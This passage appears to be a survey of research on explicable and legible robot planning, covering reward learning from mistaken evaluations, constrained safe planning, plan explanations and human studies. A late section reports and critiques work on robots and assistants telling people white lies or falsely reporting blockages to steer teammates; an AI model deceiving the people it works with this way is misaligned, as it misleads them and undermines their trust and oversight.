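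In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the evaluator sees no flaws, the scores don't show how bad a flaw is, and even a reward that favours security flaws fits the data. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 4 points to code that seems valid and has no other notable features, and 1 point to similar code with a visible flaw. A flaw must then be worth −3. If the learner knows that the evaluator missed the flaw in the earlier code, it can correct that code's score from 4 to 1.

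More generally, the evaluations determine the reward for all behaviour if the true features of any possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that people believed they saw. People can misjudge some examples, as long as their beliefs across all the examples cover everything that matters. If their beliefs leave something out, prior knowledge about the reward can make up for it. For example, four stories are enough to learn how much a child likes four features, but three are enough if the learner already knows that the child's liking for scary parts is exactly the opposite of their liking for moral lessons.

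Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model also works if it can represent everything the correct one can and the evaluations still determine the reward. But a broader model leaves at least as many possibilities open, so it may need more examples. They propose building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

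Researchers can also ask people what they believe. The coffee study asked about spills, but used the answers only to check GeReL's results. Giving such answers to the learner would have restricted the beliefs it could infer, although the learner would need a probability instead of a rating from 1 to 5. In the icy-route example, dividing the product of 10 by a reported risk of 0.5 gives the correct penalty of 20. If the person reports 0.4 but chooses as if the risk were 0.5, the inferred penalty is 25, which is still much closer than 500. Even a rough answer about one important belief could therefore help more than many additional ratings.

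## How can a robot meet expectations and stay safe and efficient?

To meet people's expectations, a robot sometimes deliberately acts on their false beliefs, which can be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot arm that hands someone a box. The person expects the robot to put the box within easy reach, next to a cup. The robot should do this if the cup is empty, but if the cup holds water, the robot might tip it over and cause an electric shock, so it should put the box further away. A person who can't tell whether the cup is empty will expect the box next to it either way.

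### Why a weighted sum gives no guarantee

Explicable policy search maximises the task reward plus $\lambda$ times the surrogate reward, so a policy that loses $L$ in task reward still scores higher overall if it gains more than $L/\lambda$ in surrogate reward. A small $\lambda$ makes this less likely but never rules it out. The gain can be very large because the surrogate reward is meant to be the logarithm of a probability, which has no lower limit. If an observer gives the safe behaviour a probability of one in a million, its surrogate reward is −13.8. With $\lambda = 10$, that is a penalty of 138, which outweighs a reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

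A weighted sum can also make a good compromise impossible to reach. Suppose a robot has three routes:

| | Task reward | Surrogate reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast route | 100 | −10 | $100 - 10\lambda$ |
| Compromise | 90 | −9 | $90 - 9\lambda$ |
| Expected route | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot takes the fast route if $\lambda$ is below 8 and the expected route if it is above 8. A designer who wants the most expected route with a task reward of at least 85 would pick the compromise, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot choose it.

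Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a one-variable problem. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit between 0 and 1. If a program instead minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$, any weight $c$ below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, while any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible.

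Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an example in which researchers wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters and needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight. A stated limit also lets people check whether a system complies, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still consider weights reasonable for soft preferences. In the box example, meeting the person's expectation could be a soft preference, but avoiding an electric shock could not.

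### A minimum return from every state

Safe Explicable Planning replaces the weighted sum with a limit. It looks for the policy with the highest return in the person's model, among those that keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of the optimal return in the robot's model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_H^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_R^{\pi}(s) \ge \delta\, V_R^{*}(s) \;\text{ for every state } s$$

Here $V_H^{\pi}$ and $V_R^{\pi}$ are the expected returns of policy $\pi$ in $M_H$ and $M_R$, and $V_R^{*}$ is the highest possible return in $M_R$. If $\delta = 0.9$, the robot can give up at most 10% of the optimal return. Because the limit applies in every state, it also holds partway through a run.

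The method assumes that the robot knows both models. It also assumes that the higher a policy's return in $M_H$, the more strongly people expect it, so the planner needs no separate measure of the distance between plans. The fraction $\delta$ makes sense only if the optimal return is positive. If the best possible return were −10, a $\delta$ of 0.9 would require −9, which no policy could achieve.

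The designer has to choose $\delta$, and Hanni and colleagues show how using a "cliff world", a 4 × 5 grid. The robot earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 100 for falling off the cliff and loses 1 for each ordinary step. It can walk along the edge without slipping, but the person thinks it might slip. Without discounting, the direct path along the edge earns 94 and the longest safe detour earns 90. The designer can therefore set $\delta$ to $90/94 \approx 0.957$, which permits the detour but excludes policies under which the robot walks off the cliff.

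This works because a fall in the cliff world is either certain or impossible. If the path along the edge carried a small risk of a fall, each percentage point of risk would lower its return by about 1.9. A path with a 2% risk would still have a return of about 90 and meet the limit. A fast robot can therefore meet the limit despite a small chance of disaster, and a safe but slow robot can fail to meet it. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unsafe behaviour has a low task return.

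### Finding the permitted policies

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state. With the limit, there may be no such policy, because a loss in one state also counts toward the loss from the states that lead to it. Suppose a robot passes through state 1 and then state 2 on its way to a goal worth 100, with no discounting. It can make a detour in each state, and each detour reduces the return in $M_R$ by 6. In $M_H$, the first detour adds 10 to the return and the second adds 5. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot can lose at most 10, so it can't make both detours. A robot that starts in state 1 should make only the first detour, but one that starts in state 2 should make the second.

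One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in $M_H$ from every state and better from some state. Neither of these two policies dominates the other. The Pareto set consists of the permitted policies that no other permitted policy dominates. The designer can choose among them by another criterion, such as the fewest turns.

Standard methods for planning with limits don't apply directly. One such method calculates how often a policy takes each action in each state, but these frequencies differ between $M_R$ and $M_H$. Hanni and colleagues therefore search through the policies themselves, after first removing actions that no permitted policy can contain. For each action, the program calculates the return in $M_R$ if the robot takes that action once and then behaves optimally. It discards the action if even this return is below the limit. This pruning never removes a permitted policy,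 but it can leave forbidden ones. In the example, each detour passes the test with a return of 94, but the two together lower the return to 88.

The exact search starts from the optimal policy in $M_R$ and changes one action at a time to an action that is no better in $M_R$, so returns in $M_R$ never rise along a branch. Once a policy breaks the limit in any state, the search can abandon that branch, because every later policy on it would break the limit too. Among the remaining policies, it keeps those that no other policy dominates in $M_H$. Hanni and colleagues prove that this search finds the whole Pareto set.

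The greedy search starts from the same policy and accepts changes that keep or raise the return in $M_H$, as long as the limit still holds. It stops when it finds no further improvement. The result isn't always in the Pareto set, although Hanni and colleagues state that it is. Suppose the first detour lowers the return in $M_R$ by 10 and raises it in $M_H$ by 5, while the second lowers it in $M_R$ by 6 and raises it in $M_H$ by 6. If the search checks state 1 first, it accepts the first detour, which uses up the permitted loss. It then can't add the second detour, and it doesn't drop the first because that would lower the return in $M_H$. The search stops, although the second detour alone would give a higher return in $M_H$ from both states.

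The greedy search is nevertheless much faster. These are the times in minutes on a laptop at $\delta = 0.90$:

| World | Exact, no pruning | Exact, pruning | Greedy, pruning | Policies in the Pareto set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cliff | 102.2 | 90.3 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Large cliff | 25.4 | 25.0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Wumpus | 359.1 | 42.1 | 0.2 | 197 |

In the wumpus world, a robot collects coins in a cave and tries to leave without meeting a monster called the wumpus. Pruning helped most there because few actions were close enough to optimal to be kept. In the small cliff world, pruning saved little time because it kept most actions. A stricter limit also shortens the search. At $\delta = 0.97$, pruning cut the exact search of the wumpus world from 0.9 minutes to 0.1.

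All these worlds are tiny, yet the larger two were manageable only because the researchers grouped similar states and made the robot act the same way throughout each group. The wumpus world has 2,116 states in which the robot has to choose an action, which the researchers reduced to 15 groups. The guarantees still hold only if the same action suits every state in a group.

### Cautious observers and a vase of water

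In the cliff and wumpus worlds, people's false beliefs make them too cautious. In the cliff world, the observer expects the robot to stay as far from the edge as possible. Safe Explicable Planning finds a path that moves away from the edge, but not as far as the observer expects. In the wumpus world, the robot's optimal policy collects both coins while staying close to the wumpus. The observer thinks the robot's moves might not take it where it intends, so they expect it to keep away and collect only one coin. At $\delta = 0.90$, the exact search found a policy that collects both coins by a longer route, further from the wumpus. The researchers chose this policy from the 197 in the Pareto set because it kept the robot furthest from the wumpus on average.

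These compromises are sensible, but they test efficiency more than safety, because the expected behaviour was already more careful and the limit stopped the robot from wasting too much effort on it.

An experiment with a physical robot tested a case in which doing what a person expected could be dangerous. A MOVO robot fetched a napkin for a person at a dining table, where a vase of water restricted its arm's movement. The person believed that the robot could reach anywhere within an arm's length and expected it to put the napkin beside the plate. That reach might have tipped over the vase, so the robot's optimal policy was to leave the napkin next to the vase, further from the person.

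With $\delta = 0.85$, the robot drove its base around the obstruction and put the napkin beside the plate. With $\delta = 0.80$, it first moved the vase out of the way. In both cases it met the expectation about the napkin without reaching past the vase, but somewhat less efficiently. The looser limit, 0.80, also led it to handle the hazardous object itself. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well $M_R$ represents the risk of a spill, because the limit on return includes no separate rule about the vase. Hanni and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and report no ratings from people, so it doesn't show whether people would find either behaviour more expected.

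### Separate limits for the task and for safety

Safe Explicable Policy Search, which Hanni, Montaño and Zhang published in 2025, extends the idea to continuous movement and to robots that learn by trial and error. It uses the surrogate reward from explicable policy search in place of a full model of the person. It also separates danger from poor performance by giving each its own limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u_H\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_R\Big] \ge d_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i\Big] \le d_i$$

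All the averages use the robot's real dynamics $T_R$. Each $C_i$ is a safety cost that the designer defines, such as 1 for every moment the robot spends in a danger zone. The limit $d_0$ is the lowest acceptable task return, and $d_i$ is the highest acceptable total for cost $C_i$.

Hanni and colleagues use the example of a car joining a motorway to show why a safety limit alone isn't enough. The passenger wants to merge as fast as possible, while the car's objective is to save energy by waiting for a large gap. A minimum distance from other cars would prevent a crash, but the car might still waste energy by braking and accelerating hard to use small gaps. Adding a limit on task return would prevent that waste. The car could then speed up and slow down gently until a larger gap appears.

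This formulation also removes a weakness of the learned surrogate reward. The program doesn't add $u_H$ to the task reward, so the scale of $u_H$ no longer affects the robot's choice of route. An unknown constant added to $u_H$ at every step can still affect that choice.

To find the policy, Hanni and colleagues adapt constrained policy optimisation, an existing algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. At each step, it estimates how a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would affect the surrogate reward and the limits, then solves

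$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta - \theta_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + b_i^{\top}(\theta - \theta_n) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_n)^{\top} H (\theta - \theta_n) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_n$ contains the current parameters, $g$ the slopes of the total surrogate reward, and $b_i$ the slopes of constraint $i$. $c_i$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit of constraint $i$, so it is negative when the policy is below the limit. The last condition uses the matrix $H$ to keep the new policy close to the old one in KL divergence, because the slopes are reliable only for small changes.

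Suppose the safety limit is 25 and the current policy's average cost is 22, so $c_i = -3$. The most rewarding step would raise the surrogate reward by 5 but the cost by 4, so the algorithm has to shorten or redirect it. Taking three quarters of the step, for example, would raise the surrogate reward by 3.75 and bring the cost exactly to the limit. Hanni and colleagues worked out a direct solution for two constraints, which is enough for the task return and one safety cost.

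They chose this algorithm because it is meant to keep the robot within its limits during training as well as afterwards. However, the straight-line estimates can be wrong, and the program has to calculate them from a limited number of runs, so a step that should bring the cost to 25 may bring it to 26.

### Tests with an assumed surrogate reward

Hanni and colleagues tested the method in PointGoal and PointButton, two simulated tasks in which a small robot has to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. In PointButton they also ran ablations, changing or removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. They then had a physical UR5 robot arm set a table. They report that the method found explicable policies within the safety limits, and the UR5 test shows that it can be used on a real robot.

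The results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real observers, because Hanni and colleagues assumed the surrogate reward instead of learning it from people. A learned reward would contain errors. In explicable policy search, the task reward can partly make up for them, as it did in the navigation tests. Safe Explicable Policy Search only requires the task reward to reach a minimum, $d_0$, and above that the robot follows the surrogate reward even where it is wrong.

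The comparison methods also had no safety constraint, so it is unsurprising that a method with one was safer. Explicable policy search with the same safety limit would be a more demanding comparison. Hanni and colleagues reject that combination because of their objections to $\lambda$, which are sound in theory but don't show how often a well-tuned value would fail in practice. The results also come from three training runs, which is few for reinforcement learning, where the outcome can vary a lot with the random starting point.

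### What a limit on the average allows

The limits in Safe Explicable Policy Search apply to averages over many runs. A safety limit of 25 therefore permits a robot whose safety penalty is 0 in half its runs and 50 in the rest.

In the example with three routes, a limit on the average task reward can even lead the robot to gamble. If it takes the fast route 81.25% of the time and the expected route otherwise, its average task reward is exactly 85 and its average surrogate reward is about −8.1, which is better than the −9 of the compromise. A program that can mix the routes freely will therefore choose the gamble, and nearly one run in five will end with a task reward of 20. Safe Explicable Planning avoids this because it considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. However, its limit still applies to an average when actions have random outcomes.

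A stricter approach blocks individual actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield, which calculates the risk of each action in each state and blocks those above a threshold. It allows every action in a safe state and only some in a critical state. In a dangerous state, every action is above the threshold, so the shield has to keep the robot from reaching one. With a shield, the robot couldn't make up for a reckless run with several careful ones. But the shield needs a model of the world and an exact definition of safety. For the robot with the box, these would have to include whether the cup holds water.

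### Learning what is safe from people

In Hanni and colleagues' method, the designer defines the safety costs. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) presents PreSa, which learns from people how well a robot does its task and whether it behaves safely. People watch pairs of recorded clips, choose the one in which the robot does the task better, and label each clip safe or unsafe. PreSa trains only on these recordings, so the robot doesn't have to try out dangerous behaviour.

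PreSa trains a policy directly, without first fitting a reward. It starts from a reference policy that imitates the recordings and scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy makes the clip's actions. If it makes them 20 times as likely overall, the score is $\ln 20 \approx 3$. The program compares this score with the average over all clips. If the average is 0, a score of 3 gives the clip a probability of 0.95 of being safe. It then solves

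$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_{\pi}(\text{person's choice})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[P_{\pi}(\text{person's safety label})\big] \ge \kappa$$

The program fits people's choices as well as it can while keeping the average probability of their safety labels above $\kappa$, which is 0.90 or 0.95 in the main tests. A weight balances these two goals, as $\lambda$ does in explicable policy search, but the program adjusts it during training, raising it while the policy misses the safety target and lowering it when the policy exceeds the target.

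The three methods differ mainly in where the limits come from.

| | Safe Explicable Planning | Safe Explicable Policy Search | PreSa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it maximises | return in $M_H$ | surrogate reward | fit to people's preferences |
| Minimum task return | a fraction $\delta$ of the optimum, from every state | $d_0$, on average | none |
| Source of the safety limit | task return in $M_R$ | the designer's safety costs | people's labels |

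Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, using preferences and safety labels they calculated from the true rewards and costs. By their published figures, its average cost stayed within the limit in 31 tasks, compared with at most 12 for the main alternative, a version of Safe RLHF that first learns separate models of reward and cost. A much simpler method, which only imitates recordings whose true costs show they are safe, also stayed within the limit in 31. PreSa matched it with less information, since it used only labels for short clips.

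PreSa's average cost was below the limit in the ten Safety Gym tasks in the paper's main table but 23% above it across all 21 tasks, so the table gives a somewhat flattering impression. Some of PreSa's safe policies were also of little use. In the harder version of PointButton, it kept its cost within the limit but earned less reward than the worst recording in the data. A minimum task return like $d_0$ is meant to rule out this kind of failure.

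In two driving tasks with real human feedback, evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each drive judged 85% of PreSa's drives to be safe, compared with 63% for Safe RLHF and 77% for a method trained on a single overall preference. With about 30 drives per method in each task, the lead over Safe RLHF is fairly convincing, but the 8-point lead over the single-preference method could easily be chance, so it is still uncertain how much the separate safety question helps. PreSa's 15% rate of unsafe drives is also too high for use on the road.

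Gong and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, a policy's safety score on the recorded clips will be close to its score on new clips. They conclude that a policy which looks safe on the recordings will probably be safe in use. But the proof assumes that the new clips come from the same source as the recorded ones. A robot in use produces its own behaviour, so it may reach states that no recording contains.

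PreSa learns from people's judgments of which clip does the task better, not which is more expected, so it doesn't make a robot explicable. Researchers could instead ask people which clip is more expected and keep the safety labels. It would then matter who supplies those labels. When Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of PreSa's labels at random, the safety cost in one task rose from 0.09 to 1.49 times the limit. False beliefs could also distort the labels. People who expect brakes to work on sleet may label a clip of a braking car as safe if the clip ends before the collision. The robot would then learn the same mistake from the safety labels as from the expectation comparisons, so the labels should come from measured outcomes or from people who know what the robot can do.

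## When should a robot explain itself instead of doing what is expected?

When a person holds a false belief, a robot can change its behaviour to match what they expect without correcting the belief. It can instead carry out its best plan and tell the person the facts that make that plan the best. If the drone's observer learns about the wind, they will expect the drone to fly the wide curve.

### What an explanation has to contain

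*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model. In the paper's example, a Fetch robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk expects the same plan without the tucking.

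Each change in an explanation $E$ either adds something that $M_R$ contains or removes something that $M_R$ lacks, such as a precondition, an effect, a cost or a fact about the initial state. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan $\pi$ is optimal in the updated model:

$$c(\pi, M_H + E) = c^{*}(M_H + E)$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the updated model, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. The right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A complete explanation is minimal if no other complete explanation makes fewer changes. For the Fetch, it is enough to add that driving requires a tucked arm, which is one change.

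A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose they later find out that driving also requires a lowered torso, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. They would now expect a separate crouching action, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it stays complete whatever else the person learns about $M_R$. The shortest monotonic explanation here includes both the fact that driving requires a lowered torso and the fact that tucking the arm lowers it.

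To find a minimal explanation, a program starts from $M_H$, makes one change at a time and computes the best plan in each new model. It stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal. In block-stacking and rover problems where the two models differed in ten ways, one to three changes were enough. In delivery problems with five differences, the explanation needed four or all five. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten.

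The definition assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. It also treats all explanations of the same length as equally good. Several minimal explanations may exist, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points to evidence that people value some of them more than others.

### Weighing an explanation against a detour

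Explaining takes time and attention, so the robot's best plan may not be worth the explanation it needs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, therefore choose the plan and the explanation together:

$$\min_{\pi,\,E}\; |E| + \alpha\,\big[c_R(\pi) - c_R^{*}\big]$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of changes in the explanation, and the bracket is the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's best one. The plan must work in $M_R$ and be optimal in $M_H + E$. With $\alpha = 0$, the planner looks for the shortest explanation, regardless of the plan's cost. With a large $\alpha$, it takes the best plan and explains whatever is necessary. A larger $\alpha$ therefore makes the robot conform less, which is the opposite effect of a larger $\lambda$ in explicable planning.

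In one example, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander whose map is out of date. The route the commander expects is blocked. To justify its best route, the robot would have to make three corrections to the commander's map. It could instead clear rubble from another passage, which takes more effort but requires only one correction, that the expected route is blocked. With explicable planning alone, the robot could not justify this compromise, because the commander would still think the expected route was open.

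The choice also depends on how often the robot will do the task. Suppose the expected plan costs 5 more than the best plan, and each fact costs 3 to explain. If one fact is enough, the robot should explain it even for a single run. If the best plan depends on three facts, explaining them costs 9, so the robot should follow the expected plan if it does the task once and explain if it does it twice.

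| Runs | Conform every time | Explain one fact | Explain three facts | Explain three facts to a new person each run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 3 | 9 | 90 |

Repeating the task $n$ times has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by $n$ if the same person is watching and remembers the explanation. A robot that meets a new person on every run should do what that person expects if its best plan takes three facts to explain.

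A robot can also explain itself in stages. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that after a software update, it could reveal a few new abilities and otherwise behave as before, so that users can catch up gradually.

### How people respond to explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested such explanations with maps of a damaged building. In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and corrected a teammate's outdated map to justify a route. Twelve only had to show that the route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal and complete. Both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some participants added other arguments,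 such as comparing the route's cost with that of another route.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes on 12 maps were optimal. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong answer lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Most people who asked for an explanation then answered correctly.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every complete explanation came with an optimal route, so a person who always answered "optimal" for these would have been right each time. Better evidence comes from a third type of explanation, which covered only the actions in the robot's plan. On some maps it showed that the route was possible but not that it was optimal, and people usually noticed this.

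People asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their own map, and 75–80% of the time when it wasn't. The later paper on balanced plans, which reanalyses this experiment, bases the comparison on two maps, with only 13 responses to expected routes and 12 to compromises. It attributes the unnecessary requests partly to the scoring, which gave people little reason to avoid asking. People also differed a lot in how readily they asked, so one value of $\alpha$ is unlikely to suit everyone.

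On average, the optimal routes in this experiment cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, the compromises cost 8.5 and needed one, and the expected routes cost 16 and needed none. If these averages described three routes on one map, the planner would choose the expected route for $\alpha$ below 0.13, the compromise for $\alpha$ between 0.13 and 0.5, and the optimal route for $\alpha$ above 0.5.

People may not believe the robot outside a game with trustworthy map corrections. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had a robot either tell its human partner what to do or explain its own actions. Commands worked best and people still trusted the robot, but many participants doubted that its explanations were true.

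The robot may not know what the person believes. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), one solution is to give an explanation that works for every model the person might have. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead waits for the user to ask a question. If the user of a wheelchair-mounted arm asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model checks whether the robot knows such an object, whether the grasp is possible, whether the robot currently sees the cup, and whether some precondition is missing. The robot reports the first check that explains the disagreement.

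The user can then object, for example by pointing out that a drawer is closed when the robot believes it is open, and the robot corrects its own model. The planners described above have no such step because they assume $M_R$ is correct. The delivery robot that stacked coffee cups on electronic devices would have benefited from such an objection.

### Letting actions do the explaining

A robot sometimes doesn't need to say anything. If it drives through a corridor that the observer thought was blocked, the observer can see that the corridor is open. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) uses this to shorten explanations, since the planner can leave out any effect that the person will see. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people can infer facts they don't see directly. If an observer knows that a robot can open only unlocked doors and sees it open a door, the observer learns that the door was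 unlocked.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes how a robot can plan for such changes of belief. In its example, a robot has to fetch four valuables from a burning building. The observer expects the shortest route, which passes along a corridor near the fire, but doesn't know that heat can damage the robot. The robot's optimal route avoids the long corridor but later takes a short passage near the fire. This would confuse an observer who had just concluded that the robot was avoiding the fire. The active explicable plan avoids the short passage too. It is slightly worse than the optimal route, but the second detour makes sense to an observer who has seen the first.

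The planner considers a set of models that the person might hold. Let $b_t(M)$ be the probability of model $M$ after $t$ actions. For a plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the planner maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{M} b_t(M)\,P(a_t \mid M) \;-\; w\,c_R(\pi)$$

where $w$ is the weight given to the plan's cost. $P(a_t \mid M)$ is the probability that a robot described by $M$ would take action $a_t$ next. To calculate it, the program lists the plans that are close to optimal in $M$, makes costlier ones exponentially less likely, and adds up the probabilities of those that start with $a_t$. After each action, it updates the belief:

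$$b_t(M) \propto \sum_{M'} b_{t-1}(M') \sum_{\bar{M}} P(\bar{M})\,P(M \mid M', \bar{M})\,P(a_t \mid \bar{M})$$

Here $M'$ is the model the person held before, and $\bar{M}$ is a model that might account for what they have just seen. The term $P(M \mid M', \bar{M})$ describes how the person combines the two.

A simplified example using the ordinary form of Bayes' rule shows the effect. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is sensitive to heat. A sensitive robot would make the detour with probability 0.9, and any other robot with probability 0.1. The probability of the first detour is therefore $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. After seeing it, the observer raises the probability that the robot is sensitive to heat to $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$. The probability of a second such detour is now about 0.65.

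The published score uses the person's belief after they see each action. In this example, it would count the first detour as 0.65 instead of 0.26, which understates how surprising the detour was at the time.

Hanni and Zhang tested the planner on block-stacking problems with 16 possible models. Over ten problems, the simulated observer's belief in the correct model rose gradually, though more slowly when up to 40% of the observations were noise. In three of the four problems used to compare plans, the active plan had the same cost and score as the robot's optimal plan, so those problems hardly test whether the method can find a compromise.

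The study with people is more informative. Sixty people recruited online, 20 for each schedule, watched a taxi decide which four guests to bring to a convention centre. Distant guests paid more. Participants were told it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. After each trip, they reported what they thought about the traffic.

| Schedule | Payoff | Active explicability score | What people concluded |
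| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 5.2 | 0.123 | mixed opinions |
| Explicable, assuming a fixed belief | −2.4 | 0.161 | light traffic |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | heavy traffic |

The active schedule gave up only 1.0 of the payoff and led people to the truth. People also found it less mentally demanding to follow than the optimal schedule ($p = 0.016$) and perhaps less demanding than the explicable one ($p = 0.064$). Hanni and Zhang report no ratings of how expected each trip was, so the claim that the active schedule was nearly as explicable depends on the program's own score.

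### Changing the workplace

A robot can't explain itself to every customer in a restaurant, which is one reason to change the room instead. In a simulation, Kulkarni and colleagues tested a program that could put barriers in any of six places so that customers would expect a robot waiter's roundabout route. When each customer came only once, the program built no barriers, because preventing the surprise didn't justify building them. When customers could return up to ten times, it built two.

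They also tried design changes in three standard planning problems, with 20 designs to find in each. The results for a single run were:

| Problem | Change in inexplicability | Change in the robot's plan cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking blocks | −85% | +10% |
| Moving on a grid | −59% | 0% |
| Delivering by truck | −29% | +8% |

In two of the problems, the changes imposed new rules on the robot, which made its plans take more work. In the truck problem, for example, the driver had to get out before anyone could load a package. Such a rule can stop redesign from being worthwhile if the task is repeated enough times. People get used to odd behaviour, so each repeat is counted as 0.9 times as surprising as the one before. Total surprise is therefore 6.5 times the first surprise over ten runs and only 9.9 times over 50, while the robot's extra work is five times as great over 50 runs as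 over ten. In one truck problem, the program made changes when there were few runs but none when there were 50.

Some of these designs are in effect explanations. Kulkarni and colleagues note that ruling out diagonal moves on the grid may in practice mean telling the person that the robot can't make them. This changes only $M_H$, so it adds nothing to the robot's costs. All these results come from simulations that assume the person notices each change and adjusts their expectations.

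### Does conforming mislead people?

In the taxi study, the schedule that best fitted people's initial false belief also left them believing it. This is a general objection to explicable behaviour, because a robot that acts as if a false belief were true gives people evidence for it, and they may later act on that belief. For example, someone who thinks the Fetch robot can safely drive with its arm stretched out might topple it when steering it by hand.

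One reply is that behaviour isn't a statement, so a robot that does what people expect hasn't lied. This is convincing when the robot would act the same way in front of a well-informed observer. For example, the simulated car that signalled before changing lanes misled nobody, and signalling didn't make its plan any worse. The reply is less convincing when the robot chooses a worse plan because of an observer's false belief, since observers reasonably treat its choices as evidence about the world.

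A second reply is that the robot may not have the time or bandwidth to explain itself. A car that has to brake on sleet can't describe the road surface first, and a rescue robot may have little bandwidth. But these limits justify conforming only in the moment. The robot can explain itself afterwards if the person will work with it again.

An explanation may also fail to change a person's false belief. Gong and Zhang distinguish ingrained biases from missing information, and a bias might survive an explanation. If it does, doing what the person expects is a reasonable way to avoid alarming them, as long as it is safe. The map experiments don't show how often this happens, because they corrected only false beliefs that came from missing information about rubble, probably the easiest kind to change. The doubts that Nikolaidis and colleagues found suggest that even true explanations sometimes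 fail. A designer who uses this argument for conforming should first check that explaining has been tried and has not worked.

Explanations aren't always honest. A minimal explanation corrects only the false beliefs that make the plan look wrong to the person, and leaves the others in place. If the planner may also change the person's beliefs in ways that contradict $M_R$, the same search can produce lies. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily.

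Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about such lies in an imaginary rescue team. In one case, rubble in several places forces a rescuer to take a roundabout route. Listing all the blockages would take a while, so the rescuer falsely tells a teammate that a single door is blocked. In another, the rescuer falsely reports that an area is clear in order to steer the teammate elsewhere.

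Participants were sharply divided over steering the teammate, with few in the middle. They accepted the white lie more readily, and about 60% approved when it was told to a robot teammate. Approval fell when they learned that a human teammate would find out. In all the cases, they judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did the same. Participants were told that each deception helped the team, which a real robot could not guarantee.

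Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a robot's information may be wrong, and that people may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that turns out badly. A robot that knowingly acts on a person's false belief might also be harder to forgive if the person finds out. However, the survey covered only active deception, not robots that do what people expect without explaining themselves.

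## Do people work better with explicable and legible robots?

Explicable and legible behaviour usually takes a robot extra time or effort, so it should benefit the people around the robot. Researchers look for four benefits: whether the behaviour matches people's expectations, whether people like it, whether they trust the robot, and whether the person and robot do the task better together. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others, though papers often treat it as evidence for them. A person may fully expect a slow robot to take the long way round and still dislike the behaviour. A person may also trust a robot so much that they stop watching it, which helps the team only if the robot is right.

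The driving study of explicable policy search collected ratings that seem to reflect liking. The 2013 legibility experiment measured how soon viewers could name the goal, but the viewers had no task of their own. Researchers have to give people and robots a shared task to find out whether people work better with such robots.

### Filling tea orders together

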